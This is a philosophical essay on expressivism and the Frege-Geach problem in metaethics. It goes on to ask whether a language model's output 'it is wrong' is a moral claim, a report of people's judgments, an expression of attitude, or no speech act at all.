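Simon Blackburn proposed in 1984 that a moral conditional expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. In Woods's version, line 1 of the argument expresses disapproval of breaking the promise. Line 2 expresses disapproval of a state of mind, namely disapproving of breaking the promise while not disapproving of getting your brother to break it. Suppose someone accepts both lines but doesn't disapprove of getting his brother to break the promise. He is then in the state of mind he disapproves of. Blackburn calls this a "fractured sensibility".

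The proposal explains how one of the thirty can accept line 2, since she can disapprove of the combination without disapproving of the act. It also connects the two uses of "breaking the promise is wrong". The sentence expresses an attitude when used on its own and helps describe that attitude when used inside the conditional.

But Blackburn's proposal makes too many arguments valid. Mark van Roojen replaces line 2 with an explicit moral claim: "It is wrong to disapprove of breaking the promise and not disapprove of getting your brother to break it." On Blackburn's account, this sentence expresses the same attitude as the conditional, so the same conclusion should follow, but it doesn't. Having that pair of attitudes might be wrong only because your brother would be hurt to find out about them, which wouldn't make it wrong to get him to break the promise. Someone who accepts the premises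 and rejects the conclusion hasn't contradicted himself, though he may have failed to live up to his own standards.

In 1988 Blackburn dropped the appeal to disapproval of combinations and used commitments instead. On this account, accepting line 2 means committing oneself to an alternative: either tolerate breaking the promise or disapprove of getting your brother to break it. Line 1 rules out the first option, leaving the second. This avoids van Roojen's counterexample, since being committed to an alternative isn't the same as disapproving of people who don't fit it. It also covers mixed sentences, because one of the options can be a belief. But it works only if tolerating an act is inconsistent with disapproving of it, and Blackburn has to explain why it is.

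### Gibbard's plans

Gibbard's 1990 theory explains moral judgments by the combinations of facts and norms they rule out. His 2003 theory replaced norms with plans. A complete plan specifies what to do in every possible situation. Someone who judges that breaking a promise is wrong is, roughly, ruling out every complete plan that doesn't include blaming people for breaking it.

If we keep the facts fixed and consider only two questions about whom to blame, there are just four plans.

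| Plan | Blame for breaking the promise? | Blame for getting your brother to break it? | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Neither premise |
| B | Yes | No | Line 2 |
| C | No | Yes | Line 1 |
| D | No | No | Line 1 |

Anyone who accepts both premises is left with only plan A, which includes blaming people for getting their brother to break the promise. Rejecting the conclusion would rule out plan A too and leave them with no plan, so the argument is valid. "Breaking the promise is wrong" makes the same contribution to both premises, because in each it separates plans A and B from plans C and D.

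Sentences that mix moral and factual claims are no harder to explain, because Gibbard pairs every plan with a full description of how the world might be. "Either breaking the promise was wrong or the friend had released him from it" rules out the pairs in which the friend had not released him and the plan doesn't include blaming him for breaking the promise.

The logic is elegant, but it isn't clear that it supports expressivism. James Dreier has pointed out that a moral realist can use the same pairs. The realist would read the second item in each pair as a hypothesis about which acts have the property of wrongness, and the table would be the same. To get an expressivist theory, Gibbard has to say what state of mind each set of pairs stands for.

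Some states of mind are hard to represent this way. One reader may be undecided whether to blame the man, while another has decided that blaming him and not blaming him are equally acceptable. Both seem to leave all four plans open. Woods thinks Gibbard can deal with this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a psychological worry about judgments of other people. To judge the man in the story, each of the hundred readers would apparently have to plan for being him, and few people seem to do anything like that.

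### The negation problem and Schroeder's "being for"

The word "not" can go in three places in the sentence "Ann thinks breaking the promise is wrong", and each gives the sentence a different meaning. Some expressivists analyse her judgment as disapproval, but "Ann disapproves of breaking the promise" has only two places for "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* describes this problem for a judgment about murder. The table applies it to the promise, and the right-hand column gives Mark Schroeder's solution.

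| What Ann thinks | Analysed as disapproval | Analysed as "being for" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann thinks that breaking the promise is wrong | Ann disapproves of breaking it | Ann is for blaming for breaking it |
| Ann does **not** think that breaking the promise is wrong | Ann does not disapprove of breaking it | Ann is not for blaming for breaking it |
| Ann thinks that **not** breaking the promise is wrong | Ann disapproves of not breaking it | Ann is for blaming for not breaking it |
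| Ann thinks that breaking the promise is **not** wrong | No analysis available | Ann is for not blaming for breaking it |

The missing analysis matters because the thirty belong in the last row. They have read the story and judge that the man did not act wrongly. Someone who has never heard of the man doesn't disapprove of what he did either, so a lack of disapproval can't distinguish the thirty from that person. A lack of disapproval also doesn't explain why "it was wrong" and "it was not wrong" contradict each other.

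Expressivists can fill the gap with a new attitude, such as Blackburn's tolerance, and say that it is inconsistent with disapproval. Schroeder objects that this assumes what they need to explain. Believing that the friend is dead is inconsistent with believing that he is not dead because the two beliefs are the same attitude with contradictory contents. Schroeder calls this A-type inconsistency. Tolerance and disapproval would be different attitudes towards the same act, and he calls inconsistency between such attitudes B-type. Schroeder makes a similar objection to Gibbard, whose formal model contains a set of plans that conflicts with planning to blame the man. He doubts that Gibbard has shown that any state of mind corresponds to this set.

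Schroeder's own proposal uses a single attitude, "being for", as a placeholder for a real attitude that expressivists would still have to identify. He stipulates that being for one thing is inconsistent with being for another if the two things are inconsistent. On this proposal, to think an act wrong is to be for blaming people for it. The word "blaming" adds a third place for "not", which fills the gap in the table. Being for blaming and being for not blaming are then inconsistent in the same way as intending to go and intending not to go.

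Schroeder has to analyse factual beliefs as "being for" too, which is a drawback of his account. This is because some sentences mix moral and factual claims. "Either breaking the promise was wrong or the friend had released him from it" has to express one state of mind, and Schroeder allows only one basic attitude. On his view, to believe that the friend is dead is to be for proceeding as if the friend is dead.

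Negation causes trouble again. The rule that worked for "wrong" implies that "The friend is not dead" expresses being for not proceeding as if he is dead. But a cautious executor who has no idea whether the friend is dead might also be for not proceeding as if he is. Believing that he is not dead requires a stronger commitment, which is being for proceeding as if he is not dead. Schroeder therefore assigns every factual sentence a pair of attitudes. To believe that the friend is dead is to be for proceeding as if he is dead and for not proceeding as if he is not dead.

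This theory was meant to contrast moral judgments with factual beliefs, but it ends up analysing both in terms of the same attitude. Schroeder worked out the consequences in far more detail than most expressivists have attempted, and he is pessimistic. He expects trouble with tense and with words such as "must", "might", "all" and "some". Other expressivists reply that he was wrong to insist on A-type inconsistency. Woods points out that approving of an act clashes with disapproving of it, although one can approve of two incompatible acts without any clash. That seems right, and it means that the negation problem doesn't refute Blackburn or Gibbard. They still have to explain why these attitudes clash, whereas cognitivists can simply point to what people believe.

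### Hybrid theories and two further objections

Hybrid expressivists try to avoid the problem by saying that moral sentences express both a belief and an attitude. "Breaking the promise is wrong" might express the belief that breaking it betrays someone's trust, together with disapproval of anything that betrays trust. The belief then accounts for the logic of moral arguments, as it does for cognitivists. But different speakers disapprove of different things, so a hearer who doesn't know the speaker's moral views can't tell which belief the sentence expresses. If the speaker's attitudes change halfway through an argument, "wrong" changes meaning too, and the equivocation returns. Some hybrid theorists fix this by giving "wrong" the same descriptive meaning for everyone, but they then have to say what that meaning is, and their view is much closer to cognitivism.

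Even a complete solution to the Frege-Geach problem might not show that people are right to reason as they do. Suppose Ann thinks that if breaking the promise was wrong, the man's sister refused to help him. She then judges that it was wrong and infers that the sister refused. If her moral judgment is only a change of attitude, she has formed a belief about the sister because of how she feels about the promise. Cian Dorr argues that this is a form of wishful thinking. Some philosophers reply that any solution to the Frege-Geach problem will also answer Dorr. Van Roojen thinks more is needed, because logic shows only that Ann's judgments don't fit together if she refuses to draw the conclusion. It doesn't settle which of them she should give up, and that should depend on her evidence.

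Michael Smith raises a related problem about moral uncertainty. Ann might be fairly confident that breaking the promise was wrong, think it was a serious wrong if it was wrong at all, and be unlikely to change her mind whatever she learns. Her confidence, the seriousness of the wrong and the stability of her view can vary separately. Desires seem to vary only in strength and stability, so if her moral judgment is a desire, one of these three features has no counterpart. Cognitivists can treat her confidence as a degree of belief and her view of the seriousness as a further belief. Non-cognitivists have offered several replies, all of which are disputed.

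### How quasi-realists can call moral sentences true

People often say things like "It's true that he acted wrongly" or "The thirty are mistaken." Ayer and Carnap could treat such remarks as confused, but quasi-realists want to show that they are legitimate. Blackburn says expressivists must "earn the right" to talk as if moral judgments are true.

Minimalism about truth makes it easier for expressivists to call moral sentences true. A minimalist holds that calling a sentence true adds nothing beyond asserting it, so "It is true that the friend died in March" means the same as "The friend died in March." If expressivists have explained what "Breaking the promise was wrong" means, they have also explained "It is true that breaking the promise was wrong." Both express disapproval of breaking the promise. A speaker can call the moral sentence true without assuming that it corresponds to a moral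 fact.

Quasi-realists treat talk of moral mistakes similarly. When one of the seventy says that the thirty are mistaken, she is making another moral judgment and standing by her first one. Blackburn takes even the seemingly neutral remark that both groups are right as a moral judgment, roughly that everyone should do whatever they think is right. Most people reject that judgment on moral grounds. A quasi-realist can therefore reject relativism without claiming that moral facts exist independently of our attitudes.

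Dreier argues that minimalism doesn't also solve the Frege-Geach problem, though some philosophers have hoped it would. They thought that if "Breaking the promise is wrong" can be true in the minimal sense, ordinary logic might apply to it. Dreier invents a word, "hiyo", to show the difficulty. People first shout "Hiyo, Bob!" to get Bob's attention, and later say "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence looks like a statement, and we can write that "Bob is hiyo" is true if and only if Bob is hiyo. We can even state the rules for inferences that use it. But we still have no idea what "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" would mean. Minimalism can't supply that meaning, because it only explains how to add "is true" to sentences that already have one.

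### Thin and thick truth-aptness

Minimalism requires distinguishing two meanings of "truth-apt". On the thin reading, a sentence is truth-apt if it has the grammar of a statement, fits into longer sentences such as conditionals and reports of what people think, and has reasonably clear standards for its appropriate use. "Breaking the promise is wrong" meets these conditions, but "Keep your promises!" does not, because "If keep your promises, he will regret it" is ungrammatical.

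On the thick reading, a truth-apt sentence must also represent the world as being a certain way, and be true or false depending on whether the world is that way. Blome-Tillmann makes this more precise by imagining a full theory of how English words determine when sentences are true. The theory would contain a rule that "is rich" applies to a thing if and only if that thing is rich. Non-cognitivists deny that it would contain a similar rule for "is wrong". In their view, the phrase shows what the speaker is doing with the sentence, as an exclamation mark does. Blome-Tillmann argues that this conflicts with linguists' findings that languages mark statements, questions, commands and wishes by means such as word order, intonation, verb endings and special particles.

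On the thin reading, moral sentences can be true or false, and quasi-realists can say so as readily as realists. Cognitivists accept the thick reading and non-cognitivists reject it. Someone who asks whether "it is wrong" can be true may therefore hear "yes" from both sides without learning what they disagree about.

Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith reject the thin reading in *Minimalism and truth aptness* (1994). They argue that truth-aptness is not minimal, and take no position on whether truth is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of this kind start from two platitudes, that truth-apt sentences are suited to making assertions and that assertions express beliefs. A sentence is then truth-apt only if it is suited to expressing a belief. Grammar can't show this, because whether a state of mind is a belief depends on its role in a person's psychology.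 If the seventy's judgment is really disapproval and disapproval is not belief, "it was wrong" is not truth-apt, even though it looks like a statement.

If this argument is right, non-cognitivists can't be refuted just by pointing out that moral sentences behave like statements. But it also creates a difficulty for quasi-realists, who want to call moral judgments true while denying that they are beliefs in the ordinary sense. Some minimalists respond by defining belief minimally too, as whatever state of mind a truth-apt sentence expresses, even if the sentence is truth-apt only in the thin sense. On this view, the seventy believe that the man acted wrongly, and no further question about their psychology is relevant.

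That response may concede too much. Once quasi-realists accept that moral sentences are true and that moral judgments are beliefs, they can also accept that there are moral properties and that moral judgments represent them, all in a minimal sense. Dreier worries that they will then agree with every sentence realists use to state their view. If so, it is hard to see what the two sides disagree about, or why anyone should call quasi-realism a form of non-cognitivism.

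Dreier suggests distinguishing realists from expressivists by their order of explanation. A realist will mention wrongness itself when explaining what makes the seventy's judgment a judgment about wrongness. An expressivist will instead describe attitudes and the way people use the word, and will explain talk of the property of wrongness in terms of those. This difference is real, but it limits how quasi-realists can use minimal properties. They can mention wrongness as often as realists do, but they can't use it to explain why people think and talk as they do.

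### What ordinary speakers accept

"It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining" could be true, but nobody could sensibly assert it. Philosophers call such sentences Moore's paradoxes. If "wrong" expresses disapproval in the way that ordinary statements express belief, "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" should sound just as bad. Woods argued in 2014 that it doesn't, and that this is a serious problem for expressivism.

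In *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023) tested the prediction on English speakers recruited online. Participants read sentences such as "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" and said whether they made sense. For comparison, they read versions with "think" instead of "disapprove" and versions about a third person, such as "Murder is wrong but Bill doesn't disapprove of it". Each participant judged sixteen sentences, which combined four types of sentence with four acts: murder, volunteering, eating meat and "what she did". The researchers varied the acts to keep people from rejecting a sentence just because they were shocked that anyone could fail to disapprove of murder.

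A preliminary study with 49 participants after exclusions found that Moore's paradoxes sounded about as odd with "wrong" as with "common". In the three main studies, the researchers varied the wording to test two possible reasons people might accept the "disapprove" sentences. Participants might have taken "wrong" to mean wrong in most cases, or to report what society thinks, which is close to what Hare called the inverted-commas use.

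| Study | Words added to the sentences | Recruited | Analysed | "…but I don't disapprove of it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 80 | 48 | Acceptance not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.454) |
| 2 | "under any circumstance" | 100 | 53 | Acceptance below chance (p = 0.002) |
| 3 | "that's my opinion" | 60 | 54 | Acceptance below chance (p < 0.001) |

In all three studies, participants were significantly less likely to accept sentences about "I" than sentences about someone else. This difference was smaller for "disapprove" than for "think". Adding "that's my opinion" made the difference for "disapprove" significantly larger than in Study 1, which suggests that some people had taken "wrong" to report other people's views. Adding "under any circumstance" did not significantly change the difference for "disapprove".

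The researchers conclude that moral language has a fairly robust connection with disapproval, though a weaker one than assertion has with belief. The connection with disapproval is well supported for "wrong", the only moral word they tested. The comparison with belief is less secure because of how they chose which participants to analyse. In the main studies they excluded anyone who accepted more than half of the "I don't think" sentences or rejected more than half of the third-person ones. This guaranteed that the remaining participants would show a contrast for "think", but no similar rule guaranteed one for "disapprove". The selection may therefore explain part of the difference between the two contrasts. The proportion of participants excluded also ranged from 10% in Study 3 to 47% in Study 2, so the groups may not be fully comparable.

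A cognitivist can accept these results too. Perhaps "wrong" ascribes a property, and hearers infer disapproval because people normally disapprove of what they believe to be wrong. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén note that the oddness disappears in "If murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it, then…", so the two halves don't contradict each other. They don't claim to have settled whether disapproval is part of the meaning of "wrong" or something people infer from its use.

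Other psychologists have tested more directly whether people think morality is objective. In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) told participants that someone disagreed with them about a statement and asked whether one of the two had to be mistaken. Participants treated moral statements as more objective than statements about taste or convention, and often as nearly as objective as statements of fact, but their answers varied considerably between moral issues. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2020) used a new design to address doubts about whether earlier studies had measured the right thing. Most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many held that the truth of a moral sentence depends on both their own moral beliefs and the dominant beliefs in their culture.

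These findings give realists little reason to claim that ordinary people agree with them, but they don't establish non-cognitivism. A moral sentence whose truth depends on someone's beliefs can still be true or false, so many of Pölzler and Wright's participants sound more like subjectivists than expressivists. Goodwin and Darley's question can't distinguish realists from quasi-realists, because both are willing to say that the other person is mistaken. People may also misjudge how their own moral words work, just as fluent speakers often can't state the grammatical rules they follow.

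## What a model says when it outputs "it is wrong"

People who misjudge how their own moral words work still use them to say something, but a model trained on the hundred answers may not be saying anything when it outputs "it is wrong" about the broken promise. A reader can take the output as a moral claim, a report of what people judge to be wrong, an expression of disapproval, or words that nobody has used to say anything.

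### Four readings of the output

Suppose Ben, one of the thirty, reads the output and replies, "It is not wrong." Whether he has contradicted anything depends on the reading.

| Reading | What would make the output mistaken? | Does it contradict Ben? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral claim | The man did not act wrongly | Yes |
| Report | Most people in the relevant group do not judge the act wrong | No |
| Expression of attitude | Nothing makes it false, though it can be insincere | No, but the attitudes clash if somebody has the one expressed |
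| No speech act | Nothing, though a reader who relies on it can be mistaken | No |

On the moral-claim reading, the output is a claim that the act is wrong, which is also how cognitivists interpret the seventy people's answers. If the man did nothing wrong, the output is false, even if it had matched all hundred answers.

On the report reading, "it is wrong" means something like "most people in this group judge the act wrong". That is true in the promise example, and Ben can agree with it without changing his mind. It would be false of a group that mostly excused the man. The report can be true or false, but it isn't a moral judgment, since a pollster with no opinion about promises could make it.

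If the output expresses disapproval, Ben disagrees with it in attitude, as Stevenson's two executors disagree about the house. But disagreement in attitude requires someone who has the attitude. A card printed with "Boo!" expresses no one's disapproval while it lies in a drawer. A quasi-realist who relies on minimalism about truth can still call the verdict mistaken, but she is then making her own moral judgment.

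If nobody has made a claim, Ben has nothing to contradict. Engineers may still count the output as an error when it differs from the survey answers, just as they would count a thermometer reading that is three degrees off.

If the model does what the seventy do, it makes a claim if cognitivists are right about the seventy, and otherwise expresses an attitude. The other two readings deny that the model does what the seventy do.

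### Moral words in inverted commas

Hare held that moral judgments are prescriptions. People who cheerfully say "I know it's wrong" and do it anyway look like counterexamples. Hare answered that they may be using "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to refer to what others judge wrong.

Suppose a teenager warns her cousin that it is "wrong" to wear jeans to their grandmother's church, meaning only that the congregation thinks so. If the congregation doesn't mind, her claim is false. But she hasn't made a moral judgment, because she can say it without objecting to the jeans herself.

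Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993) discusses inverted-commas uses in *Logic, Fact and Representation*, in a chapter on the development of Hare's theory and the challenges to it. The idea is a suspiciously convenient defence of the theory, since it lets Hare set aside any awkward example as a quotation. But people do sometimes talk like the teenager, whether or not Hare was right about everyone else.

On the report reading, the model's output is an inverted-commas use of "wrong", without the quotation marks. It reports what the people whose judgments the model was trained on would call wrong. One reason to accept this reading is that engineers who retrained the model on a more forgiving group's judgments would get a different verdict without having to decide which group was right about the promise. This isn't conclusive, because a person brought up elsewhere might also judge the promise differently,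 and we don't infer that her moral judgments are reports about her upbringing.

If "wrong" means "most of us disapprove of it", as some subjectivists think, then reporting that most of us disapprove of an act is very close to claiming that the act is wrong. Anyone who rejects that definition needs to distinguish the report from the claim.

### The sentence and the act of uttering it

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses a contrast adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose ants crawling through sand leave a trail that looks exactly like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants haven't said anything. But if a logic student named Luke sends a friend the same words, he has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

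A speaker can also utter meaningful words without asserting anything, like an actor who announces on stage that the king is dead. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore ask only whether a model's words refer to things, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

Grammar doesn't settle either question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that competent speakers recognise assertions by surface properties, such as the indicative mood, while theories of assertion look for deeper properties. Both "it is wrong" and the sentence spelled out by the ants' trail are in the indicative mood.

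### The argument that the output means nothing

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) rests on two premises: words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions, and language models don't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. In one example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they interpret her as saying something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, Sita's intention helped determine what her words meant, even though her hearers had a more natural interpretation.

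They then extend the argument to all words. Marks and sounds get their meaning only from a community's conventions, and the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English.

The word "wrong" suits their argument because its ordinary use and its inverted-commas use look the same on the page. The teenager and a sincere critic of jeans in church seem to differ in what they intend. If a model intends nothing, then intention can't make its output a moral claim rather than a report.

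For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require conscious intentions. It would be enough if a concept that represents flying mammals explained why Sita says "bat". They argue that models have nothing equivalent, partly because software breaks text into tokens by how often sequences of characters occur, not by what they mean. Each token gets the same numerical code whatever the writer meant by it. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, and engineers can train the same kind of network on protein structures or brain scans.

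The argument about codes can't rest on a word's initial code alone. A model starts with the same vector, or list of numbers, for every "bat", but its later layers adjust that vector based on the surrounding words. The vector for "bat" can therefore end up different in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Whether such internal states amount to concepts is a further question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why meaningless outputs are so useful. They say readers give the outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. Readers should choose the interpretation likely to teach them the most. If a chatbot outputs "a bat is a mammal" in answer to a question about flying animals, it makes sense to pretend that "bat" means the animal.

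In the promise example, this advice favours the report reading. The model learned only from the respondents' answers, so a reader will learn most by pretending that the output is about the respondents.

### Words with a history

Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read one short, false article saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. But Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen draw this point from externalism, the view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as a word's history.

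Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet where the stuff that looks and behaves like water is a different chemical, XYZ. Even before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, "water" refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those are the substances that speakers on each planet have used the word for. People can also refer to things by deferring to experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech.

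The text a model learns from has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's words can refer despite its lack of contact with the world, just as Luke's can despite his ignorance. Reference depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community. They are unconvinced by the usual arguments that it doesn't, but they don't claim to have proved that it does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. He learned the name from other speakers but doesn't use it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that speakers may need an implicit intention to use words as their community does. They leave open whether models can have such an intention, and warn against demanding more of models than of children.

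Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever do not require the intention. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, they propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of the relevant information in its training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if a famous boxer dominates the training text, the name would refer to him even when a chatbot tells some other Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to applying the principle mechanically. It is weaker if the name's recent history also counts, since a chatbot that takes the name from a customer's message is presumably continuing the customer's use of it.

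### Whether "wrong" works like "water"

Each user of the word "water" can pass its reference on to the next because there was water for the first users to name. Metaethicists disagree about whether there was anything comparable for "wrong" to refer to when people first used it.

If naturalist realists are right, wrongness is part of the natural world, and people may have been responding to it, however imperfectly, when they used the word "wrong". The model's "wrong" could then refer to wrongness, as Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano. Training the model on survey answers wouldn't change the word's meaning to "what most respondents condemn", just as Luke's misinformation doesn't make his "Peano" refer to Gödel.

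But suppose two communities both use "wrong" to guide what they do and whom they blame. In one, people have always used the word in response to harm, and in the other, in response to broken trust. If "wrong" worked like "water", it would refer to a different property in each community, and people from the two communities who argued about the broken promise would not actually be disagreeing. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who developed a case of this kind called Moral Twin Earth, argued that such people do seem to disagree. Hare's point about translating "good" suggests the same.

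This matters for models because their training text comes from many communities. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this diversity might leave the reference of a model's words indeterminate, as sometimes happens on a smaller scale with people. There is little risk of this with "water", since everyone on Earth drinks the same stuff. With "wrong" the risk is greater, and deferring to experts doesn't help much, because the seventy and the thirty may not recognise the same moral experts.

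Non-naturalists usually think that wrongness doesn't cause anything, so no causal chain can connect it to the word "wrong". But numbers don't cause anything either, and people use "seven" without difficulty. Perhaps understanding such words depends on knowing which inferences they support. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, suggest that this may be true of moral and mathematical concepts, which seem to depend less on the senses than the concept of red does. If so, a model could partly grasp "wrong" through inferences such as "if it was wrong, he owes someone an apology".

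Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that inferences are enough to give a word meaning, even the word "and". An electronic switch called an AND gate gives a positive output only when both inputs are positive, just as a sentence joined by "and" is true only when both parts are true, but the switch doesn't mean "and". A pattern of inference gives a word meaning only if the things it connects already mean something.

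Error theorists can say that the model inherits a word that fails to refer, like "phlogiston". For expressivists, the model can at most inherit a way of using the word, just as a program that prints "ouch" prints an English word with its usual meaning although nobody is in pain. If "it is wrong" means "I disapprove of it", inheriting the phrase doesn't settle whom "I" refers to. Someone who copies out Luke's diary doesn't inherit Luke as the referent of "I".

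Cappelen and Dever's principle could even support the report reading. The information the model associates with "wrong" comes from respondents, and it is unclear whether wrongness itself helped to cause their answers. If it did, the model's word might denote wrongness. Otherwise, the dominant source might be people's disapproval, and the word might denote whatever they tend to condemn.

Inheritance can therefore make the model's sentence truth-apt only if the sentence is truth-apt when the seventy use it.

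### Describing acts or describing people

Asserting something takes more than producing a meaningful sentence. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, describes as influential the view that a speaker who asserts a proposition commits herself to its truth. According to Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

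One common way to identify something's function is to look at its history. The function of a heart is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping blood explains why animals still have hearts. Philosophers call such functions etiological. Butlin and Viebahn argue that the outputs of a model that has only been pretrained don't have a descriptive function. Williams and Bayne explain that the only function of such outputs may be to be statistically probable. If engineers have fine-tuned a model for correctness, or for staying faithful to its sources, its outputs may have a descriptive function.

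If a model trained to match moral intuitions can make claims that are true or false, we still need to know whether "it is wrong" describes an act or people's intuitions about the act. Training rewarded the model for matching people's answers, whether or not they were correct, which suggests that the function of "it is wrong" is to describe people's intuitions.

Engineers can reward a model for matching people's labels without its answers describing those people. They do this when they train a model to name capital cities. Whether the answers describe the labelers depends on how the engineers treat a wrong label. If a worker writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the engineers correct the label because they are using the labels as a stand-in for geography. But if they want to know only what people think about promises, they have no reason to correct a sincere answer.

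Delphi's makers present their model as a description of people's judgments, so the function of its verdicts is most plausibly to describe people. If another developer corrects labels she considers morally mistaken, she is treating the labels as evidence about the acts. Her model's verdicts then more plausibly describe the acts, though perhaps only as she sees them.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) calls the appeal to etiological functions influential but proposes another way to identify what a system represents.

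### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Butlin and Viebahn think current models fail the sanctions requirement. Williams and Bayne explain that, on this view, an asserter can be sanctioned only if its audience keeps track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users can learn how reliable a chatbot is, and feedback training may make it sensitive to people's assessments.

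The third condition is harder to meet. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself, but losing credibility isn't bad for the thermometer. A chatbot would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to matter to it, and they see little reason to think that either is true of current chatbots.

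Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots' outputs are often informative, which is partly why people keep using them. Chatbots also seem to switch between different kinds of speech, so we object to a falsehood in an answer but not in a story. And they can defend, explain or retract a statement.

The objections concern understanding, mental attitudes, awareness of other minds and the norms of assertion. The objection about other minds comes from Paul Grice's account of communication. On his account, someone who asserts that it is raining intends her hearer to believe it, partly because the hearer recognises that intention.

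Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models can't form intentions about other people's beliefs because they can't understand causes. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tiehen holds that no system can learn causes from correlations unless it starts with some causal assumptions. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain show that rain was more likely if the local church had recently prayed for it. The researchers who studied the records think that droughts explained both the prayers and the rain, because droughts led people to pray and tended to end in rain, but the correlation alone can't show whether this is right. On Tiehen's view, if understanding people means knowing what causes their behaviour, models don't understand people.

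Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim about these models is controversial. Feedback training also differs from reading old church records, because the model's own outputs affect the scores it receives. A defender of the argument would need to show that this difference doesn't matter.

Williams and Bayne themselves think assertion comes in degrees. When a parent asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", she seems to be doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo. But she may only partly understand the word and know little about what her parent believes. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and argue that chatbots do something similar, though with a different mix of abilities.

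This account fits a chatbot better than a simple model trained on the promise survey. If that model can output only "it is wrong" or "it is not wrong", it can't give reasons, retract a verdict or tell a story. It is much closer to the thermometer. A chatbot might output the same sentence and then respond when the user asks why. The sentence could therefore be a proto-assertion when the chatbot outputs it but not when the simple model does.

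In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) denies that current models can assert. He argues that speakers in a cooperative conversation respect each other's goals, and that we ought to respect anyone who respects us in this way. He concludes that because we don't owe language models that respect, they aren't cooperative speakers and can't give us their word as people do. Others reply that airport passengers can learn as much from a computer's announcement as from an employee's. That may be enough for passengers who only need a gate number, but someone who asks whether he wronged a dead friend may want an answer that somebody will stand behind.

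### Assertion by proxy

Perhaps the company or the user is responsible for the verdict instead. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to Philip Nickel, who compares machine speech to the request an eight-year-old makes when her father sends her to a shop for flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for the request. On this view, a chatbot can convey someone else's moral claim without making one itself.

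Often nobody fits the father's role. A chatbot's developers don't read each answer before it appears and may disagree with it. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a case where someone more clearly fits the role: a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses its outputs. A hospital could similarly adopt a model's moral verdicts as its own policy. But Delphi's makers don't endorse even the judgments they trained it on. At most, Delphi might assert by proxy that people make those judgments.

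Williams and Bayne also report an objection from Butlin and Viebahn. When a proxy merely reads out a script, only the person who supplied the script asserts anything. But a proxy with discretion about what to say is itself asserting what the principal believes, so it needs the same abilities as any other asserter. If a model is a proxy of this second kind, its output "it is wrong" reports the developer's opinion.

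The user's case is simpler. A user who copies "it is wrong" into a letter to the man and signs it has made the moral claim himself, so Ben can contradict him and ask him for reasons.

Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that treating chatbots as proxies leaves a gap in responsibility. Assertions, promises and orders create commitments between particular people, but a chatbot's user may find that nobody has taken on the commitment. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility that includes them.

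### Training target, phrasing and uptake

Training a model on unedited survey answers favours the report reading. If developers correct the answers by their own moral standards, the moral-claim reading becomes more plausible. Pretraining on ordinary text favours neither, since such text contains both moral claims and reports.

But the bare sentence "it is wrong" looks like a moral claim, and the developer can't turn it into a report just by intending it as one. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, Sita can't use "boot" to mean part of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand. A developer who explains the intended meaning only in a technical paper has the same problem with users who will never read it.

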